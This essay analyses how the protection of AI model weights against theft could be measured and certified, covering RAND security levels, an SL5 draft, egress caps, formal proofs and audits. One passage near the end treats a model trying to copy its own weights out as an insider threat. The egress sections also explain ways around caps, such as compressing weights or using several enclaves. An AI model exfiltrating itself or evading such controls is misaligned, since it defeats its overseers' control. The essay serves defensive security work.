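RAND counts a security layer as independent if the security team believes it would hold even after an attacker had defeated all the others. Testers attack each layer separately, and if one fails, the whole system fails the review. RAND explains the increase from two layers to four and then eight by attackers' growing supply of zero-days and other surprises, but it does not derive those numbers from data.

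Extra layers are attractive because, if each layer fails independently in a share *f* of attacks, all *n* layers fail together in a share of only *f*ⁿ. With *f* = 0.3, four layers fail together in 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%, of attacks.

Now suppose that some weakness lets an attacker through every layer at once, and that it is present in a share *c* of attacks. In the remaining attacks, the layers fail independently as before. The share of attacks that succeed is then

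*c* + (1 − *c*)*f*ⁿ

| Number of layers | Attacks that succeed with no shared weakness | Attacks that succeed with a shared weakness in 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | 14% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 5.8% |
| 8 | 0.007% | 5.0% |

With the shared weakness, going from four layers to eight barely helps. Halving the shared weakness to 2.5% with four layers would help more, reducing successful attacks to 3.3%. The weakness could be an administrator who can change every layer's settings, or a flaw in a chip that all the layers use. A capable attacker would look for such a weakness, so 5% may be too low an estimate for a state attacker.

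Testing layers separately doesn't show how often they fail together. If a layer stops all nine test attacks, testers can be 95% confident that it fails no more than 30% of the time. Testing four layers this way would take 36 attacks, which a large company could afford. Multiplying the four 30% limits gives 0.8% for the whole system, but this assumes that the layers fail independently, which the 36 attacks don't test. Confirming the 0.8% limit directly would take about 370 attacks on the complete system, all of them unsuccessful.

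RAND's rule is still a sensible design principle. A system with two separate layers survives the loss of either one, however likely each is to fail, and asking whether each layer would hold without the others can expose a shared component. But the number of layers is a poor basis for comparing systems, because a developer with three independent layers may be safer than one with eight that all rely on the same login service.

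### The draft standard for SL5

RAND wrote in 2024 that achieving SL5 was not yet possible. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out what it might take. It is a preliminary draft, published in March 2026 for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group whose technical work involves about 100 people from AI companies, data-centre firms and government. The draft's listed contributors include OpenAI's security chief, Anthropic's deputy security chief and a former security chief of Google DeepMind, though they do not necessarily endorse all of it.

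The draft assumes an OC5 attacker, which has about 1,000 people and up to $1 billion. The Task Force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore concentrates on work that takes years, such as constructing buildings and persuading chipmakers to change their designs. Thiergart and colleagues state that SL5 also requires many other controls, so a company that met every requirement in the draft would still fall short of SL5.

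Their design puts the weights in enclaves, small and tightly controlled areas inside a network with no outside connections. Only approved and signed code can run there. Each enclave must fit in one building, which could make it impractical to train a model across several data centres. Data sent between buildings on the wider network must pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the link.

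Thiergart and colleagues are not sure that it will be enough. They ask whether anyone can secure long-distance links against states, even with several encryption devices in a row. They also ask whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, and whether software can reliably detect training data that an attacker has poisoned. The answers could change the requirements. In the draft, they also find that the confidential computing in current commercial AI chips is still inadequate, partly because manufacturers don't try to protect against physical attacks.

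Unlike RAND's levels for weights, the draft also aims to protect research, software and the data going into and out of models, and to prevent sabotage as well as theft. Thiergart and colleagues also summarize the goal more boldly, describing SL5 as security that "could plausibly thwart" top-priority operations, without RAND's qualifiers "be claimed to" and "most". A developer that claims SL5 will have to specify which version it means.

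### Levels for algorithmic insights

In July 2026, RAND published a second set of security levels, for the techniques and know-how behind AI progress. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) keeps the five attacker classes and lists 44 attack routes. Someone can give away an important technique in a short conversation, so protecting techniques depends more on people and on dividing knowledge between teams than protecting weights does. A developer might reasonably aim for SL4 for its weights and only the second level for its techniques and know-how.

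The study drew on 20 experts, ten of whom attended a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. It improved on the earlier method by having the experts judge how well defenders could counter each attack, as well as whether attackers could carry it out. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues compared the two judgements to find levels that looked too weak or too strong. This addresses part of what was missing in 2024, although both judgements are still expert opinion. The experts gave yes-or-no answers, which the researchers combined into a five-point scale, so a high score mainly reflects how many experts said yes. An attack that everyone considered feasible but difficult could score as high as one everyone considered easy.

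The experts again agreed on the lowest two levels and disagreed about the higher ones. This time, they divided partly by professional background. Some from traditional cybersecurity questioned whether costly physical measures, such as soundproofing and shielding against radio leaks, were necessary, while most from intelligence considered them essential for defending against states. A panel with more former intelligence officers might therefore have set a stricter standard based on the same facts. The intelligence officers may well be right, since they know how such operations work, but they may also overrate the methods they spent their careers using or countering.

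Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduced the 2024 attacker classes unchanged, although what an attacker can do on a given budget has changed a great deal since then. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run on AISI's undefended Zero Energy range fitted well within an OC1 attacker's limits of several days and $1,000. This does not mean that any amateur can now defeat a well-run company, but RAND's 2024 scores estimated how feasible attacks were at the time, and RAND warned that feasibility could change substantially for some routes. A measure that RAND placed at SL3 because amateurs could not manage the attack may now belong at SL1.

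### How developers and researchers use the levels

Researchers have used the levels as design targets. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a way to move a system from SL3 towards SL4 by making it take days or years, instead of minutes or hours, to copy the weights secretly. RAND's definitions contain no such times, so the paper had to express the level as something engineers can measure.

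Developers tend to add their own hedges. The 2025 review of safety policies describes a developer whose framework specifies security "generally aligned with RAND SL 2" when a model can enable certain kinds of misuse. The review gives this half marks for setting measurable security thresholds, crediting RAND's numerical description of the attackers but criticising the vague "generally aligned" and the missing probability.

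Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that individuals and relatively small teams won't become much more dangerous, including by stealing the weights. This would probably require precautions against "opportunistic theft". Anthropic expects to meet that standard continuously but does not guarantee it. The standard does not require protection against a state that targets Anthropic.

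Anthropic recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace scarce experts in creating new biological or chemical weapons, or automate the work of top research teams. It says it cannot commit to these industry-wide recommendations on its own. Its plan for models that automate research includes ambitious research projects on stopping the best-resourced attackers, but no promise to reach SL4 by a given date. A reader of the policy could easily mistake the SL4 recommendation for a description of Anthropic's current security.

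The recommendation also conflicts with the SL5 draft. Anthropic wants developers of models that automate research to show that even teams backed by top-tier states would gain little from theft, and thinks SL4 would probably be enough. The Task Force cites the case of a company close to fully automating AI research as a main reason for building SL5. By RAND's definitions, SL4 protects against leading states' standard operations but not their top-priority ones. A model that could automate AI research seems likely to be a top priority, so the Task Force's choice fits the threat better. Anthropic adds, however, that the right level depends on which attackers remain outside a credible international safety regime.

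Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February lists controls against weight theft among the company's current "ASL-3" protections, a category it defined itself. ASL-3 and SL3 belong to different schemes, so the ASL-3 label does not show that the company can stop every OC3 attacker. By August, improvements in AI models' hacking ability had become the biggest cause of changes in the company's risk reporting and had affected the appendix on weight security, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

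Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also includes weight security among the measures for blocking harmful actions by its own models. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider threat, but leave specific defences to later drafts. RAND's five OC classes describe human operations by their staff, time and budget. A model already running inside the company needs none of these, so the classes don't clearly indicate which security level would stop it.

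## What could certify a protection level for weights

Experts can recommend protective measures, but a certifier has to say that the measures work. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) explains why that is hard to test. A successful attack shows that a system was insecure, but years without one don't show that it is secure, because the attack may not have happened yet. Herley had used a six-character lowercase password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but that doesn't prove the password is safe.

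No observation can establish that a system is secure, so in general nobody can refute the claim that something is insecure. For the same reason, nobody can refute the claim that a measure is necessary. To refute the claim that weights need eight independent layers of protection, for example, someone would have to show that a system with seven is secure. Herley concludes that lists of recommended measures can only grow, because new attacks justify adding measures but no observation can justify dropping one. RAND's benchmarks for SL1 to SL5 could grow in the same way if regulators treated every item as compulsory.

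A certificate instead claims that certain measures are enough to stop a certain attacker. Herley accepts that a successful attack can refute a claim of this kind, so the argument is less damaging to certification than it first seems. But the claim needs definite terms, because nobody can show whether a real attacker was "sufficiently motivated". A more definite claim would be that ten professionals with $1 million, starting from one employee's laptop, cannot copy the weights out over the network within 30 days, which someone could test by hiring ten professionals to try.

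Herley also assumes that people recognise a bad outcome. This assumption is reasonable for an emptied bank account but not for weights, because a thief who copies them leaves the original in place. RAND reports that at least one leading model, and perhaps a second, has already leaked permanently. The public learned of those leaks because the weights appeared online. A spy would keep stolen weights private, so a false claim of protection against states could go undetected for years unless testers checked it.

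### What five failed attacks would prove

Suppose a developer somehow knows that five top-priority state operations have independently tried to steal its weights, and that all five failed. If each attempt had a probability *p* of succeeding, the chance of five failures in a row would be (1 − *p*)⁵. This stays above 5% as long as *p* is below

1 − 0.05^(1/5) = 0.45

so the 95% upper bound on the success rate is still about 45%. The next operation could have almost an even chance.

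The bound gets weaker if some thefts go unnoticed, because the developer then counts them as failed attempts. If a share *h* of successful thefts goes unnoticed, the developer has to divide the upper bound by 1 − *h*.

| Attempts with no known success | Upper bound if the developer notices every theft | Upper bound if it notices half |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 90% |
| 10 | 26% | 52% |
| 19 | 15% | 29% |
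| 59 | 5% | 10% |
| 299 | 1% | 2% |

If 55% of thefts go undetected, five attempts with no detected theft set no upper limit on the attacker's success rate at 95% confidence. Even if all five had succeeded, there would be about a 5% chance (0.55⁵) that the developer detected none of them.

Real developers are in a worse position than this, because they don't know how many attempts there have been. A year in which they detect nothing may have included three failed operations, one successful one, or none. Waiting for more data won't help much, because RAND estimates that a leading state can run only a few OC5 operations a year against all its targets. Nineteen against one developer could take a decade or more, and both the network and the attackers would change completely in that time.

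Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made a similar argument in 1993 about software that must almost never fail. Confirming with 95% confidence that an aircraft system fails no more than once in a billion hours would take three billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. Engineers can shorten the wait by running many copies at once, but an AI developer cannot arrange for more states to attack it.

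These calculations use only the record of attacks. An assessor who understands how a system works can often conclude more, particularly if some part of the system limits every attacker regardless of skill.

### Limits on how fast weights can leave

An egress limit comes closest to such a bound. However clever the thief, copying a file over a network takes at least

size of the stolen file / total rate at which data can leave

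In the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues, hardware at the edge of each weight enclave caps the rate of outgoing data. The cap is meant to hold even if an attacker has defeated every other protection undetected. The draft sets no figure, so each developer has to choose a cap low enough, given the size of its model, that copying the weights would take a thief unacceptably long. Developers also have to run regular tests in which someone tries to get data out.

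The figures in the table are for weights that fill 2 terabytes. The third column is for a thief who first shrinks them to a quarter of that size. The last column shows roughly how many people the developer could serve at once under the cap, if each receives 50 tokens of text a second and a token takes up about four bytes.

| Cap on outgoing data | Time to copy 2 terabytes | Time to copy 500 gigabytes | People served at once |
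|---|---|---|---|
| 10 megabytes a second | 2.3 days | 14 hours | 50,000 |
| 1 megabyte a second | 23 days | 5.8 days | 5,000 |
| 100 kilobytes a second | 231 days | 58 days | 500 |
| 10 kilobytes a second | 6.3 years | 1.6 years | 50 |

At 1 megabyte a second, a thief would finish copying the weights in far less than 122 days, the median time that espionage intrusions in Mandiant's data went undetected. At 100 kilobytes a second, copying would take longer than that median but less than the 393 days that BRICKSTORM intrusions went undetected on average. Those figures come from ordinary companies, though, and a developer that counts every byte leaving an enclave should notice a steady leak much sooner.

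The last column shows why the method suits some uses better than others. A bandwidth of 100 kilobytes a second might be enough for a laboratory that runs its best model only for its own researchers, but not for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, even if it compressed its text. The draft's design depends on the weights being much larger than the outputs that have to leave the enclave, and Thiergart and colleagues say that developers need other controls when they aren't. To save bandwidth, they suggest, for example, removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, or letting the protected model send out only a high-level plan for an experiment, which less capable models outside the enclave then carry out.

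Anthropic already uses egress limits. Its February 2026 risk report lists them first among ten notable controls and says they make theft of multi-terabyte weights slower and easier to detect. This claim is more modest than the one in the draft, and the report gives no rate, so an outsider cannot work out how long a theft would take. The report says these protections do not cover state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, roughly ten non-state groups with state-level resources, or insiders with lasting access to systems that process the weights. Anthropic wrote that stopping such attackers would take more investment in security than it had made by then.

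An egress limit restricts only the data that passes through it, so an employee can still carry two terabytes out of the building on a pocket-sized drive. The draft requires developers to use encrypted drives for transfers too large for the cap. It also mentions a speculative arrangement in which drives would carry gradients, the numbers that show how to adjust the weights during training, between buildings every day. The security of data moved this way depends on who handles the drives and who holds the encryption keys.

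A thief may not need the weights at full precision. Engineers routinely shrink models by storing each weight with fewer bits, which somewhat reduces their quality. Going from 16 bits to 4 shrinks a 2-terabyte file to 500 gigabytes and cuts the time needed to copy it out from 231 days to 58. The thief would have to do this inside the enclave, where only approved code is supposed to run, but an assessor should still allow for it.

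Extra copies of the weights also weaken the bound. If a developer has ten enclaves, each holding the same model and capped at 100 kilobytes a second, a thief who got into all ten could take a different tenth from each and finish in 23 days. The bound depends on the total rate across every place that holds the weights, including backups and any copy at a supplier, so the caps don't help if there is a forgotten copy on an ordinary server with no cap.

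Some valuable information is also too small for a cap to protect. RAND points out that an engineer can memorize a model's architecture, the structure its weights fit into, and leave with it. A rival can also train another model on the model's answers, which pass through the cap as legitimate traffic.

The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about egress limits, as they did about many of the stricter measures, perhaps partly because the limits burden ordinary work. But egress limits are unusual among security measures because more funding doesn't help an attacker copy data faster through the same cap. Even a state can only look for a way around the cap, such as tampering with the hardware before delivery, and an assessor can list those ways and check them.

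### Machine-checked proofs

The hardware and software that enforce a cap may contain flaws. Developers usually look for software flaws by testing. One common method, fuzzing, runs a program on huge numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes. But a program that has run on a billion inputs without crashing may fail on the next one, just as a system that has never been breached may still be breached.

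A mathematical proof can cover every input. Such proofs used to take experts years, so few programs had them. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company and its partner Theorem used Claude to prove security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Anthropic restated the expected results of existing fuzz tests as properties of the compiled programs, Claude wrote the proofs, and the proof checker Rocq verified them. Each proof shows that a test program will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check on any input under 64 megabytes.

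*Guarantees in Security* (Böhme, 2024) describes memory errors and related faults as the largest class of security flaws today. A proof that a component has no such flaws could give a developer what even a thousand failed red-team attacks could not, which is assurance that no attacker will find one there, whatever their budget.

The proofs have a narrow scope, however. They cover 239 entry points, which are particular ways of calling the libraries, and do not rule out other bugs in them. They also apply only to programs that do one thing at a time on a simulated computer with a RISC-V processor, a type that few data centres use. And a program that never crashes can still do the wrong thing, such as sending a file of weights to someone who should not have it.

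Google DeepMind's *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) went further with a single program. It used AI agents to prove that the software library behind the messaging app Signal has several security properties, including that the two sides can verify each other and that their initial key exchange stays secret. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which the proof checker Lean accepted. Nobody needs to read those lines, but people do have to trust about 26,000 other lines, which state what the code should do and how the processor behaves. A mistake in these could mean that a valid proof establishes the wrong thing.

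According to Böhme, a proof guarantees that certain properties hold in a certain model of the system if certain assumptions are true. An attacker can look for a gap in the properties, the model or the assumptions. Researchers proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, keeps data confidential. The proof took 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of code. Four years later, other researchers published Spectre, an attack that infers secrets from tiny differences in how long a processor takes to run a program. The proof's model of the processor left out these timing differences, though the proof itself contained no error. Böhme quotes a passage from *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* in which Herley and van Oorschot rule out any rigorous proof that a real system can withstand all attacks.

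Herley distinguishes assumptions about what attackers cannot do from assumptions about what they can do, and the first kind is easier to correct. If a proof wrongly assumes that nobody can break a certain cipher, a successful attack exposes the mistake. If it wrongly assumes that attackers can read the list of scrambled passwords, the developer may pay for unnecessary protection without finding out. The first kind of mistake is more dangerous for a certificate, so a certifier should list each thing the proof assumes attackers cannot do and have testers try it.

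For weights, proofs are probably most useful for small components on which everything else depends. A developer might prove that the software controlling an egress limit never lets through more than the permitted rate, or that an enclave runs only signed code. Running only signed code would not by itself prevent the composition attacks that Thiergart and colleagues warn of, in which someone arranges harmless, approved operations into a sequence that leaks the weights. One remedy in their draft is to allow only operations that the developer has verified to be safe singly and in combination. Proofs might help with that verification, but they would not stop an administrator from accepting a bribe.

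### Audits and assurance levels

A bound on copying time is reliable only if the facts behind it are accurate, such as the true cap and the number of copies. An outsider cannot see these from the internet, and a developer has reasons to present them favourably. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* that independent auditors with secure access to private information verify developers' claims, including claims about model theft.

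Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, for how much confidence an audit's findings deserve. AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. They propose AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At AAL-2, auditors see more private information, rely less on what the company tells them and examine the company as a whole. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

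An AAL measures confidence in a finding, whereas RAND's security levels (SLs) measure strength of protection. An auditor could establish at AAL-2 that a developer has reached only SL2, which would be good evidence that its protection is weak. A report at AAL-1 that another developer has reached SL4 would be less reliable, because the auditor would have relied largely on the developer's own documents. Even a high AAL can show only that the SL4 measures are in place, not how often they would stop an attack by a state.

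Auditors can still settle factual questions, and much of a certificate depends on those. They can inspect the device that enforces an egress limit, search for extra copies and choose the dates of staged intrusions. To discourage inflated findings, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, and staff to wait before moving between auditors and developers. They also call for experiments with payment methods that make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine. Giving auditors deep access also adds a risk, because a spy might recruit or impersonate someone who can inspect the systems around the weights.

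Outside audits may soon become more common. On December 3, 2026, the White House said Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start before they have a common standard to apply.

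### What an honest certificate could say

A certifier could combine these kinds of evidence if it certified protection against a particular attacker on a particular route instead of awarding a general grade. The table gives an invented example for a developer with one enclave.

| Part of the certificate | Example |
|---|---|
| Attacker | Up to ten experienced professionals with $1 million, using AI models available on the test date |
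| Goal | Copying out a usable version of the weights, at least 500 gigabytes |
| Route covered | The enclave's network connection, starting from a stolen employee account |
| Routes left out | Drives, insiders, radio leaks, hardware altered before delivery |
| Assumptions | No other copy exists; nobody can usefully shrink the weights below 500 gigabytes; the cap works as designed |
| Physical bound | 100 kilobytes a second in total, so at least 58 days to copy the file |
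| Measured detection and response | Defenders stopped all 19 staged transfers within 20 days |
| Confidence in the findings | AAL-2 |
| Expiry | Six months, or immediately if an assumption fails |

This is the inequality that nuclear engineers and Schwartau use, but with a calculated minimum time instead of a guess about the attacker's speed. Defenders have 58 days from the start of copying to stop a transfer, and they stopped all 19 staged transfers within 20 days. If the staged transfers resemble real ones, the certifier can be 95% confident that defenders would stop at least 85% of real transfers within 20 days.

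The developer can check its margin for error. If a thief shrank the weights to 250 gigabytes, copying them would still take 29 days. But if the developer opened two more enclaves with the same cap, the total rate would triple, and the minimum time to copy the weights at full size would fall to 19 days. That change alone would invalidate the certificate.

It also meets Herley's demand for a falsifiable claim. One transfer of 500 gigabytes in under 58 days would refute the physical bound, and several missed transfers in a new round of tests would cast doubt on the 85% figure.

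The entries go out of date at different speeds. The cost of an attack can fall by more than half within months, so results from staged intrusions need frequent renewal, and even six months may be too long to wait. The physical bound changes only when the cap, the weights or the number of copies changes. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings state the conditions under which they hold and lapse automatically when one of those conditions fails. They also recommend combining occasional thorough reviews with automatic monitoring of whatever changes quickly. For this developer, software could check the total rate every minute and suspend the certificate if it rose.

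The example falls well short of certifying SL3, although its attacker resembles OC3. RAND lists 38 attack routes, and a thief will choose whichever works best. To be 95% confident that the defenders stop at least 85% of attempts on every route, a certifier would need to stage 41 attacks on each, or 1,558 in all, and the defenders would have to stop every one. These numbers allow for the chance of a misleadingly good result on any of the 38 routes. AI agents might make that many tests affordable for ordinary hacking, but not for bribery or burglary. The tests also wouldn't cover any route missing from RAND's list.

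For top-priority state operations, the certifier would have to leave more of the table blank. No testing company can imitate a thousand specialists with techniques years ahead of public knowledge, so the 85% figure would not apply to them. The 58-day minimum for copying the weights over the network would still apply if its assumptions held, but a state would try to break those assumptions, perhaps by altering the device that enforces the cap or by finding a second copy of the weights. A certificate against such an attacker could state a minimum copying time and the conditions it depends on, but not a probability of stopping the theft.

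Buyers already accept narrow labels for other products, such as the TL-15 rating for safes, though regulators and customers may find the narrowness of this one frustrating. A company's marketing department could also misrepresent it as "certified against theft".

Part of the certificate would have to stay confidential, because publishing every detail of a network's defences would help thieves. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors give the full report to the company's board, and in some cases to regulators, and publish a shorter version. The public version could omit the network design but still specify the attacker, the kinds of route covered and the expiry date.
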